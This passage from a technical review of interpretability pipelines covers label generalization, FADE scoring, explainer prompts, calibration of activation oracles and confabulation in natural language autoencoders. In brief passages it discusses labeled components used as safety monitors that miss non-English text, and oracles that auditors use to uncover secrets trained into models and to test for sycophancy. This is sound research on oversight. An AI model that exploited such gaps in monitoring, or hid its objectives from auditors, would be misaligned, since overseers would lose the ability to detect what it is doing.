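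The count is better used to decide where to spend money on discrimination scoring. A pipeline can search its labels for duplicates and close paraphrases, then run the full test only on those latents. If a label scores near 0.5, the pipeline should give the explainer passages from both latents and prompt it to state the difference. The people who labeled the 722 latents had often noticed a difference. Their notes on "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing and position in the sentence. If no rewording raises the score, the SAE may have divided one concept arbitrarily, as in the pairs of mathematical latents that Kim and colleagues describe. The entry should then name the whole group of latents that share the label.

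### Labels that fail in other languages

Activating excerpts usually come from text that is mostly English, so a label may describe only how a component behaves in English. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Any difference in results between the two versions must therefore come from the script, not the meaning or wording.

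For each sentence, Karne selected latents that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, which suggests that these latents respond to the sentence's meaning. Karne then kept those whose Neuronpedia labels described content, such as "political leaders". The table gives the miss rate, which is the percentage of latent-sentence pairs in which the latent is inactive on another version of the same sentence.

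| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, latents missed Serbian 30.1 percent of the time on average over the two scripts, about four times as often as reworded English. They missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. A latent labeled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier but active on the other three versions. Miss rates were higher for languages and scripts that are probably less common in training data, though Karne did not directly test whether this explains the difference.

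Some of the gap between English and Serbian comes from the study's design. Karne chose latents that were active in English and Russian, which favors those languages, and describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. Karne also measures activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent active only earlier counts as a miss. A more general latent may be active instead in Serbian, in which case the model has not lost the concept.

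Filtering by label did not measurably change the miss rates, and labels from two different explainers gave similar results. The cause therefore seems to lie in the latents, and a better explainer working from the same English excerpts would not have detected it. The labels are more incomplete than wrong, since in a manual check of some missed latents, most labels fit the latents' strongest examples.

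An evaluator can test a label by translating some of the activating passages and checking whether the latent stays active. The baseline should be an English paraphrase, because even reworded English had a miss rate of 7 to 15 percent. If the miss rate is much higher for translations, the label should name the languages in which it works. Karne suggests drawing the explainer's examples from several languages from the start. If someone plans to use the component as a safety monitor, the test should cover every language in which the monitor will run. Karne tested the labels in only three languages and one family of models, so the size of the gap elsewhere is unknown.

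### Is the label or the component at fault?

A low score can mean that the label is bad, or that the component has several patterns or none. Kim and colleagues point out that scores also depend on how well the SAE has separated the model's activations, before any explainer is involved. FADE, the system by Puri and colleagues, uses four measures to narrow down the cause.

**Clarity** tests whether text written from the label activates the component. The software compares the activations $a_c$ on that text with the activations $a_n$ on random natural text:

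$$\text{clarity} = \bigl|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\bigr|.$$

The result is 0 if the written text activates the component no more than random text does, and 1 if the activations on the two kinds of text don't overlap. **Responsiveness** uses the same formula on natural passages, after a language model has rated whether each one contains the concept. **Purity** uses the same ratings to measure whether the strongest activations occur only on passages with the concept.

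**Faithfulness** tests the component's effect on what the model writes. The software sets the component to several strengths and measures how often the concept appears in the output. If $R_0$ is the share with the component switched off and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, the score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}.$$

For example, an increase from 5 to 24 percent gives 0.2. The measure misses components whose role is to suppress a concept.

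The first three measures are more useful together than separately because different faults produce different combinations of scores. The first three rows of the table follow cases that Puri and colleagues describe, and the last row is an inference from how the measures work.

| Result | Likely fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | The label is close but imprecise, like "belt" for "under someone's belt" | Rewrite the label |
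| Low responsiveness and purity | The label is too broad | Narrow it with hard negatives |
| The label fits the main concept, but purity is low | The component has other patterns | Group the excerpts and label each group |
| All three low | The label is wrong or there is no pattern | Try a better explainer, then test for a shared pattern without a label |

A single score would hide these differences. Puri and colleagues examined labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained to get high simulation scores. Many neurons had low purity despite high simulation scores. The 10 percent with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than the average neuron on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. A pipeline that selected labels by simulation alone would therefore keep many components that respond to more than one pattern.

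Comparing different labels for the same components shows how much a score depends on the label. For one SAE with about 16,000 latents, Neuronpedia's labels had an average clarity of 0.43 and a purity of 0.60. New labels by Puri and colleagues raised these to 0.57 and 0.69. The latents were the same, so the old labels must have been partly responsible for the low scores, and dropping every low-scoring latent would have discarded some that only needed a better label. An SAE with about 65,000 latents had a clarity of 0.46, lower than the relabeled smaller SAE. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes precise labels harder to write.

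Faithfulness should be judged separately from the other measures. It averaged only 0.21 for both sets of labels, and labels based on the tokens that a latent promotes reached 0.29 but had a clarity of just 0.38. If a label passes the first three measures but fails on faithfulness, the pipeline should publish it only as a description of what activates the component. If all the measures stay low with several explainers, the pipeline should use the result of intruder detection to decide whether the latent stays in the queue or becomes a candidate for "no shared pattern".

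## Getting an explainer to decline and to report its confidence

Scoring can reject a bad label only after the explainer has written it, and some false labels pass by chance. It would help if the explainer declined when it found no pattern and otherwise reported its confidence. Most explainers do neither. Their prompts rarely let them decline, and their training does little to encourage it.

### What published prompts ask for

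Paulo and colleagues released their pipeline as software called delphi. Its prompt requires a final interpretation and gives the explainer no way to decline. An earlier step-by-step prompt from EleutherAI comes closer to allowing this, because it tells the explainer to look for patterns in the marked words "if there are any". However, the explainer must still write an explanation even if it doesn't find a pattern.

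The SAEBench prompt rules out a negative answer by stating that each neuron activates on some particular word, substring or concept. It also requires a one-sentence summary of at most 20 words. An explainer that accepts the prompt's premise has to treat any failure to find a pattern as its own mistake.

Neuronpedia uses several prompts, including OpenAI's from 2023, which Neuronpedia changed in May 2025 to ask for more concise labels without openings such as "phrases related to". Another prompt imitates the short labels that Anthropic wrote for its own research, and has recently produced the labels "con" and "be". A third prompt set the limit of 3 to 20 words for the explainer whose reasoning the site stored as a label. That reasoning also repeats the prompt's other rules, which call for a specific phrase and forbid lists of tokens and "words related to". None of these rules mentions declining.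 Readers can't check what the explainer was allowed to answer for many of the site's older labels, because the exact procedure is not documented in detail, according to *Circuit Insights* (2025).

The ban on "related to" makes labels easier to read, but it also removes a hedge. If labels can say "cancellation" but never "related to cancellation", a reader can't tell a loose association from an exact match.

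The stored reasoning shows how the explainer handles poor evidence. For one component, the most activating tokens included "Q", "Sho", "Pak" and "of". The explainer noted that the component promoted very diverse tokens, which ruled out a single category of meaning. It then proposed that the pattern was "more structural" and kept searching. This was reasonable to test, since some components do have structural roles, but an explainer that must produce a phrase can always offer a structural explanation, because nearly any token comes before or after something.

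Research prompts from 2026 differ on whether an explainer may give more than one explanation. A baseline prompt in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) asks whether there is a coherent theme, but if the examples are diverse, the explainer must list the two or three most prominent patterns. This works well for a neuron with two meanings, but it gives a neuron with none two or three false labels instead of one. The prompt in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reuses delphi's wording and forbids lists of possible explanations, so a component that responds to both chess openings and baking soda must get a single label. The same prompt then asks whether the component relates to harmful behavior, so a forced label can lead directly to a safety judgment.

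The labeling instructions in *From Directions to Regions* (2026) allow a negative answer, since the explainer can label a pattern semantic, syntactic or none. They count a pattern as real if it appears in most of the strongly activating examples, with two or three exceptions allowed. This definition matters as much as the option to answer "none", because without it one explainer might decline over a single odd excerpt while another might accept a pattern that fits four excerpts out of twenty.

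A better prompt would list the allowed verdicts, with separate ones for "too little data" and "no pattern found", and set a minimum share of excerpts that a pattern must fit. It would also ask the explainer to name the excerpts that don't fit before it answers, so that software can check the count. The length limit should apply only to labels. Even with these changes, an explainer that is allowed to decline may not do so at the right times.

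### Why guessing pays

Suppose an explainer gets 1 point for a correct label and 0 for anything else. If a guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, it scores 0.1 points on average and a blank scores 0, so guessing is the better choice. The problem is worse if a pipeline ranks explainers by average detection score and counts a missing label as zero, because a worthless label scores about 0.5 by chance.

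The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests of language models. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold that the model is told in advance. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

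$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point when $t = 0.5$, 3 points when $t = 0.75$, and 9 points when $t = 0.9$. The right value of $t$ depends on how much harm a false label does.

The same rule can serve as a reward in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested the case $t = 0.5$ on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This cut wrong answers by more than a quarter compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) trained models to state a confidence $q$ with each answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that number. A model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. This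 training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary training made calibration worse.

Neither study trained an explainer, which would pose two extra difficulties. First, the reward depends on whether a label is correct, and nobody knows the correct labels for most components. A scorer would therefore have to judge the labels, and an explainer trained against a lenient scorer would learn to write labels that are too broad. Second, declining can be the right answer. For a component that researchers built to have no pattern, "no shared pattern" should earn the full point and "too little data" should earn nothing. Otherwise, the explainer would have no reason to distinguish the two.

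A penalty can also teach a model to decline every time. If an explainer is right on 22 percent of questions and can't tell which ones, then with $t = 0.5$ it loses 0.56 points per answer on average and scores best by always declining. The reward therefore helps only if the explainer has some internal signal of when it is right.

Training for activation explainers has mostly encouraged guessing. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers when its confidence is low, because they did not train it to express uncertainty. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue that LatentQA, the question set used to train that oracle, also encourages guessing. They say the activations often don't contain the answer to a question, so an oracle that has to answer anyway may learn to invent one.

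For the replacement, a language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question must be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change gave the largest single improvement on the paper's benchmark, from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. At first it also led to more invented detail, which the paper attributes to the oracle making more specific claims. A test that counts only false statements will favor vague answers, because they are hard to prove wrong.

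### Five measures of an oracle's confidence

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech used Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word task to test whether existing oracles have a usable signal of when they are right. Each secret word is an exact answer, so no person or model has to judge the oracle's answers. The target models only hint at the word, so the oracle can't find it by reconstructing the text.

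The researchers compared five ways to attach a confidence to an oracle's answer. They tested each method on four oracles, one each for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. They used 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model (such as "Hint me") and three ways of asking the oracle for the word, which gives 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In each sample, the oracle received one layer's activations from the last ten tokens of the target model's prompt.

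The software can estimate the oracle's confidence in its answer by multiplying the probabilities that the oracle gave to the tokens of the answer word. This estimate tends to be too low because the oracle can express the same answer in several ways, and the product counts only one.

**Agreement.** The oracle answers the same question 20 times with some randomness. The most common word is the answer, and its share of the samples is the confidence:

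$$c = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}].$$

If 15 of the 20 samples are "blue", the confidence is 0.75.

After answering, the oracle is asked, "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" and writes a number.

**Scored confidence labels** use much the same question, but the software computes the oracle's probability for each of five replies, from "very low" to "very high", instead of having the oracle write freely. In the version reported below, the confidence is the probability of "very high".

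With **scored candidates**, the software computes the probability of each of the 20 possible secret words as the answer and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The most probable word is the answer, and its rescaled probability is the confidence. Unlike the other methods, this one requires a list of possible answers.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp judged the results in two ways. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the confidence can be read as a probability. The software sorts the $N$ answers into ten bins by confidence and computes

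$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b \rvert,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in a bin, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Zero is perfect. AUROC, applied here to confidence, shows how often a correct answer outranks a wrong one, and 0.5 again means no signal. Both are necessary. An oracle that is right 22 percent of the time and always reports 22 percent has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't help anyone choose between answers.

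Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.255 / 0.840 | 0.131 / 0.835 | 0.037 / 0.666 | 0.151 / 0.905 |
| Agreement over 20 samples | 0.057 / 0.829 | 0.147 / 0.851 | 0.177 / 0.724 | 0.134 / 0.887 |
| Written number | 0.582 / 0.516 | 0.753 / 0.404 | 0.783 / 0.500 | 0.562 / 0.531 |
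| Scored confidence labels | 0.425 / 0.812 | 0.069 / 0.778 | 0.181 / 0.635 | 0.088 / 0.813 |
| Scored candidates | 0.078 / 0.940 | 0.080 / 0.936 | 0.090 / 0.922 | 0.131 / 0.959 |

Asking an explainer to write a confidence score with its answer is the easiest method to set up, but it worked worst for these oracles, and the scores were useless on every one. Gemma-2-9B's oracle wrote "100" on almost every sample and was right 21.7 percent of the time, hence its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, the scores were higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

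The scored confidence labels carried some information about the oracles' accuracy, because the probability of "very high" tended to be greater when the answer was right. But "very high" was the most probable label on nearly every sample, so an oracle that picked a label would have been as uninformative as one that wrote a number. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp suggest that chat models tend to write high confidence whatever the activations contain.

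When no labeled answers were available, agreement was the safest choice for free text because its worst ECE (0.177) was lower than that of any other free-text method. For ranking answers, it was hardly better than the probability of the answer, as each had the higher AUROC on two of the four oracles. Agreement takes twenty generations and the probability takes one, so an auditor who only wants to know which answers to check first can use the probability.

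### Tuning the confidence

How well agreement is calibrated depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of 0.3, Gemma-2-9B's oracle gave the same answer so often that its ECE was 0.613, compared with 0.040 at 1.75. The best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across oracles. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp chose it by finding the temperature at which average agreement matched accuracy on a few secret words with known answers. Five words were enough to get close to the best result on the remaining words. Ten samples per question gave nearly the same AUROC as twenty.

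A more general remedy is to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a probability, using answers known to be right or wrong. When the researchers fitted the curve on a random half of the samples, the ECE of the written number on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.579 to 0.009. But the curve had only learned the oracle's average accuracy, and the number still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. When they fitted the same kind of curve on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE was 0.219.

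The difference arises because some words are much harder than others. With agreement on Qwen3-8B, the oracle found "moon" in 83 percent of samples and "rock" in 12 percent. Anyone calibrating an explainer should expect components to vary in difficulty too, and should test on components that are entirely absent from the fitting data. Splitting each component's excerpts between fitting and testing would make the calibration look far better than it is.

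The researchers also tried three measures based on how an oracle receives activations. For the simplest, they varied the strength of the injected activations and checked whether the answer stayed the same. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.76 on three oracles but at chance on Gemma-2-9B. None of the three measures was as useful as well-tuned agreement.

### Scoring a list of candidates

Scoring the candidates gave the best AUROC on every oracle. It also raised accuracy to 53–65 percent, compared with 22–43 percent for free-text answers. Among the most confident half of the answers, at least 90 percent were correct.

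The improvement is largest where the oracle's wrong free-text answers name none of the 20 candidate words, as at least 98 percent of them did. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the secret word still had the highest score among the candidates, compared with the 5 percent expected by chance. A list of candidates excludes generic words, which otherwise take probability away from the right answer.

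These errors make the free-text results less informative about labeling. A reader can easily see that "secret" isn't an answer to a question about a secret word, so the AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89 for agreement mostly measures how well confidence separates correct words from obvious filler. Separating true component labels from false ones is probably harder, because a false label can be just as specific and plausible. The candidate scores are better evidence about labeling because their wrong answers were all plausible words.

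The method needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. That is why Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp call this the hardest and most important case. A labeling pipeline could build a list by collecting proposed labels from several explainers and removing duplicates, then score each label against the component. No one has shown that this works for components. If the true label is missing from the list, the method will still pick one of the others, as *Network Dissection* would have done without its minimum overlap.

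### No model without a secret

Every target model in the study held a secret word. Any output that named none of the 20 candidate words counted as wrong, so "I can't tell" would have counted the same as a wrong guess. Empty outputs, which made up 14 percent of the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's total, also counted as wrong. Scoring the candidates always produces one of the 20 words. The study therefore measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones when an answer exists, but not whether an oracle can report that there is nothing to find.

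The same confidence measures might also show when a model has no secret. The 20 candidates might then get similar scores, and repeated samples might disagree. But an oracle may default to one word whenever the activations contain no useful information, and then both agreement and the top candidate's score would be high. Agreement is especially vulnerable to this problem. In one variant that concentrates sampling on the likeliest outputs, all ten samples were identical whether or not they were right.

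The researchers could easily add the missing experiment by running the same oracles on the original models, before any secret was trained into them, and counting how often the confidence exceeds the threshold used for real secrets. Early layers could serve as a second control. In Qwen3.6-27B, the secret word can't be read above chance before layer 28, even though the model holds a secret. The study reports accuracy for every layer, but confidence only for the one layer chosen for each model. High confidence at an early layer would show that the measure responds to the question and not to the activation.

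A plain "no" from an oracle isn't evidence of absence either. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles for Qwen models often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the content. On a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance level. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" predicted the correct answer with an AUROC of 0.83. The scores therefore contained much of the relevant information, but the oracle's bias toward "No" kept it out of the answers. Developers who let an explainer reply "no pattern" should check for a similar bias by comparing the probability of that reply for components with and without a known pattern.

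### Keeping only the answers that recur

Agreement can also serve as a filter. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question in the secret-word task and kept an answer only if at least 80 percent of the samples agreed. The filter raised the share of answers that were right from 46.6 percent to 94.3 percent, but the oracle then answered only 19.4 percent of the questions.

Over 1,000 questions, this means 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. Whether that is an improvement depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the unfiltered oracle scores −68 and the filtered one 172. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the filtered oracle still scores about 84, compared with 0 for never answering. With no penalty, the filter cuts the score by more than half, from 466 to 183. Lowering the agreement threshold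 keeps more answers at lower precision, and both change gradually.

These figures also come from models that all had a secret. Nobody has measured how often the oracle gives a consistent answer about models without one. If it did so for just 5 percent of another 1,000 questions, that would add 50 false answers to the 11, and a quarter of all answers that pass the filter would be wrong.

Labels for components need one more step, because two explainers can express the same idea in different words. "Calling off an event" and "cancellations" should count as agreement. One solution is to check whether a scorer accepts the same excerpts under both labels. If it does, the labels agree for practical purposes.

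On Neuronpedia, two explainers labeled the same latent of Gemma 2 2B from a passage containing "non-consecutively", and one wrote "con" while the other wrote "science/tech". These labels predict activation on very different text, so at least one must be wrong or incomplete. For a latent of Llama 3.1 8B, also on Neuronpedia, two explainers from different companies both wrote "consciousness". Their agreement is better evidence than a single label, but explainers that read the same excerpts can make the same mistake. The surest way to reduce this risk is to give each explainer different excerpts.

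### Invented detail in natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders are an extreme case of an explainer that always gives an explanation. The verbalizer's reward depends only on the reconstruction, so leaving out a doubtful detail increases the reward only if including it would have made the reconstruction worse.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this text the source supports. A judge model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, received the verbalizer's paragraphs and the passage up to the point of the activation. It split the paragraphs into single claims and marked each as supported, contradicted or unsupported. A claim that followed reasonably from the passage counted as supported. The judge left out predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation, since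 the passage can't confirm or refute them.

Of the claims from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, 92.6 percent were unsupported or contradicted for Qwen2.5-7B, 83.1 percent for Gemma-3-12B, 76.3 percent for Gemma-3-27B and 76.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. These claims took up more than half of the text for all four.

One passage stated that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly conveyed that the passage gave someone's real name, but it offered three different names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. A reader who saw only one of them might have believed it. The three together show that the verbalizer was guessing, just as disagreement between samples would.

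The paragraphs were still useful. Given only their text, the judge model classified properties of the passage, such as its topic or tense, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. It also picked the true continuation out of ten options 97 to 99 percent of the time.

### Why a false claim can carry information

An invented detail can help the reconstructor by pointing to the right region of activation space. The surnames "Gellell" and "Ellzell" are wrong, but they resemble "Grizzell" more than a random name would. A false mention of a particular Korean king also indicates that the passage concerns Korean history of a certain period, which would help more than the true but vaguer description "a historical text".

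Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, but deleting false claims related to the passage did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, so the reconstructor was evidently using the related false claims. The trend is clear only on average, and a single deletion is weak evidence of whether a particular claim is true.

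A claim can also describe the model correctly even when the passage doesn't support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, a word the model had not yet written. It also quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that appears nowhere in the prompt. To check whether the rabbit was a real plan, the researchers replaced the rabbit references with mouse references, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house". The verbalizer had therefore described a real plan and a made-up heading in the same output, with nothing in the wording to distinguish them.

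The figure of 76 to 93 percent therefore measures how often a reader cannot confirm a claim by checking the text, not how often claims about the model are false. Text is usually the only thing a reader can check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the verbalizer's output on the last ten tokens of a passage and found that claims which recurred across tokens were true more often, so they trust recurring details more than isolated ones. However, neighboring tokens have similar activations, so a mistake could recur for the same reason as a true claim. The comparison also covers only claims about the passage, so it does not establish whether recurring claims about the model's thinking are more reliable.

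### More invention with better reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude autoencoders stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that the rate rose. They combined the rate of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects into one index, whose correlation with reconstruction quality over the course of training was 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 respectively. The two studies used different target models, judges and definitions, any of which could explain the disagreement.

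Those correlations are weaker evidence of a cause than they appear. Reconstruction quality rises steadily in training, so anything else that drifts upward will correlate with it. The share of unsupported claims also rose by at most 11 percentage points late in training and ended at 78 to 84 percent, so about two-thirds or more of the claims must have been unsupported before the reconstruction reward was applied. At that stage, the verbalizer had only learned to turn activations into summaries written by another language model. Much of the invention therefore seems to come from asking for a detailed summary when the only input is one activation.

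Meanwhile, the paragraphs became more specific to their passages. Lek and colleagues paired similar passages that had different answers to the same question, such as who lent a book to whom. They took the probability that the judge assigned to the correct answer when it had the right paragraphs, and divided it by the probability when it had the paired passage's paragraphs. The logarithm of this ratio rose from 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4. Most of the increase came from the wrong paragraphs becoming more misleading, and the rest from the right ones becoming more helpful. This is consistent with the verbalizer stating more specific details, some of them correct.

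### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward. The reconstructor makes a single guess at the activation, and this ignores some kinds of information. Let $H$ be the true activation and $u$ the guess, both of length 1, and let $\mu$ be the average of all activations that fit the verbalizer's text. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu,$$

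and the best possible guess reduces it to $2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$. Only the average matters. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The true statement "it is horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But right and left still average to zero, so the expected error is 2 with or without the statement, and the verbalizer gets no credit for it.

Flow-NLA replaces the single guess with a denoising task. The software mixes the activation with random noise, and the reconstructor uses the text to help estimate that noise. If the activation points right and the noisy version lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" now rules out up and improves the estimate. The reward adds up the results over noise levels from almost pure noise to almost none. In the example, the true statement earns about $\ln 2$, the value of halving the possibilities.

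The table gives the percentage of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Target model | Anthropic's release | Repeat of the standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | no release | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA also had fewer writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. Its accuracy in classifying the passage was within one percentage point of the standard training, and it was equal or slightly worse at picking the continuation. It scored 2 to 4 points lower on Qwen and Apertus, and 2 points higher on Gemma, at predicting whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification.

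The theory explains why the new reward can credit true but partial statements, but not why inventions should become rarer, because the reward still never compares a claim with the passage. Lek and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the reduction as an empirical finding. They also caution that technical differences between the runs make it hard to attribute the whole effect to the reward. With 61 to 73 percent of claims still unsupported, a reader can't trust individual details in Flow-NLA's output either.

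Comparing the text with the passage during training would be a more direct remedy. Lek and colleagues decided against it because it would pull the explanations away from what the activation alone contains. A verbalizer penalized for every unsupported claim might have learned not to mention the rabbit. Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling many explanations of the same activation and training oracles on questions about the topics that recur. This would teach an oracle to discuss those shared topics. Teaching it to decline would also require questions whose correct answer is that the activation doesn't contain the information.

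## How often a "no coherent concept" verdict is right

An explainer that can decline to label a component can err by reporting no pattern where one exists, or by labeling a component that has none. A wrong label can be tested later, but a wrong "no pattern" verdict gives people little reason to look at the component again, and a search of the model's labels will never find it.

Two numbers describe how good such verdicts are. Recall is the share of patternless components that receive the verdict. Precision is the share of "no pattern" verdicts that are right. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all components has no pattern, recall is $r$, and the pipeline wrongly gives the verdict to a share $f$ of the coherent components. Then

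$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 40 percent of an SAE's components have no pattern, a pipeline that has 80 percent recall and wrongly rejects 10 percent of coherent components would be right in 84 percent of its "no coherent concept" verdicts. On a better SAE, where only 5 percent have no pattern, the same pipeline would be right in 30 percent of them. Precision measured on one SAE therefore doesn't apply to another. Recall alone means little, because a pipeline that rejects every component has perfect recall.

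### What three experts called noise

Kim and colleagues carried out the most direct study of these verdicts so far, covering all 16,384 latents of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Each latent came with 20 excerpts from across its range of activation strengths, labels from three explainers, three scores for each label, and a measure of how much the explainers agreed. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours working through this material alone.

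The DECODE tool divides the expert's work into three steps. The expert first checks pairs of similar latents for concepts that the SAE has split arbitrarily. One latent, for example, seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own latent. The expert then judges whether the labels fit the excerpts. If they don't, the expert decides whether the explainers missed a surface pattern such as a shared word ending, missed a context such as a topic or tone, or had nothing to find, which is called "noisy activation".

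Each expert hand-sorted 85 to 106 latents into final categories. Classifiers trained on those choices, together with the tool's cutoffs, sorted the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed context | 731 (4%) | 243 (1%) | 590 (4%) |
| Missed surface pattern | 70 (under 1%) | 1,187 (7%) | 820 (5%) |
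| Arbitrary split | 57 (under 1%) | 18 (under 1%) | 42 (under 1%) |

The three totals for noise are very close, but that may be partly because of the tool. It rejects the labels of every latent whose average score falls below a cutoff, and Kim and colleagues chose the default cutoff so that roughly half of the latents would pass. The experts could move the cutoff, but they started from a near-even split. Only 18 to 24 percent of the latents they labeled by hand were noisy, but the tool picks typical cases first and ambiguous ones later, so those latents are not a random sample. Neither the totals nor the hand-labeled percentages are good estimates of how many latents in this SAE have no pattern.

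To check the verdicts, one author of the paper spent about eight hours judging the 233 latents that at least one expert had labeled by hand, without seeing the experts' choices. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same latents and gave reasons, which the author consulted before settling on a final reference category for each. Kim and colleagues then compared the experts' sessions with a rule that used only score thresholds. The table gives the percentage of each reference category that the sessions and the rule each recovered.

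| Reference category | Score thresholds | The three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy activation | 10 | 67–87 |
| Well explained | 84 | 55–75 |
| Arbitrary split | 77 | 23–44 |

In this study, a label's score was a very poor guide to whether the latent had a pattern, since 58 percent of the noisy latents met the thresholds for being well explained. But the experts were also stricter, and failed to recognize 25 to 45 percent of the well-explained latents. They probably classed some of these as noise, because their disagreements were mainly about the line between those two categories.

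The paper's main results include recall for the noisy verdict but not precision, the share of those verdicts that are right. For a rough calculation, suppose recall is 80 percent and 45 percent of all latents get the verdict. Then 89 percent of the verdicts are right if the experts' sessions wrongly classify 10 percent of coherent latents as noisy, but only 53 percent are right if they misclassify 30 percent. Both rates are compatible with the published figures.

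Most of the verdicts also came from the classifiers, which did much worse than the people who trained them. Kim and colleagues report a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the five categories) of 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' hand labels and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifiers' labels. The reference set overrepresents hard cases, so the classifiers may do better on the other 16,151 latents, but nobody has checked. Pooling the hand labels of all three experts gave 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for each complete session, but nearly all of that gain came from replacing classifier labels with human ones. Kim and colleagues consider the labels good enough to identify noise as the most common failure in this SAE, but too unreliable for fine distinctions between the causes of failure in single latents.

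"Noisy activation" is also a broader category than "no shared pattern". Kim and colleagues acknowledge that latents with several meanings, or with a role in the model's output, may need their own categories. DECODE has no such categories, so experts may have called some of these latents noisy. The experts also couldn't type in a sentence to see whether a latent responded, a feature one of them asked for. The verdict therefore means that a reader saw no pattern in 20 excerpts, and a pipeline should record it as "no pattern found".

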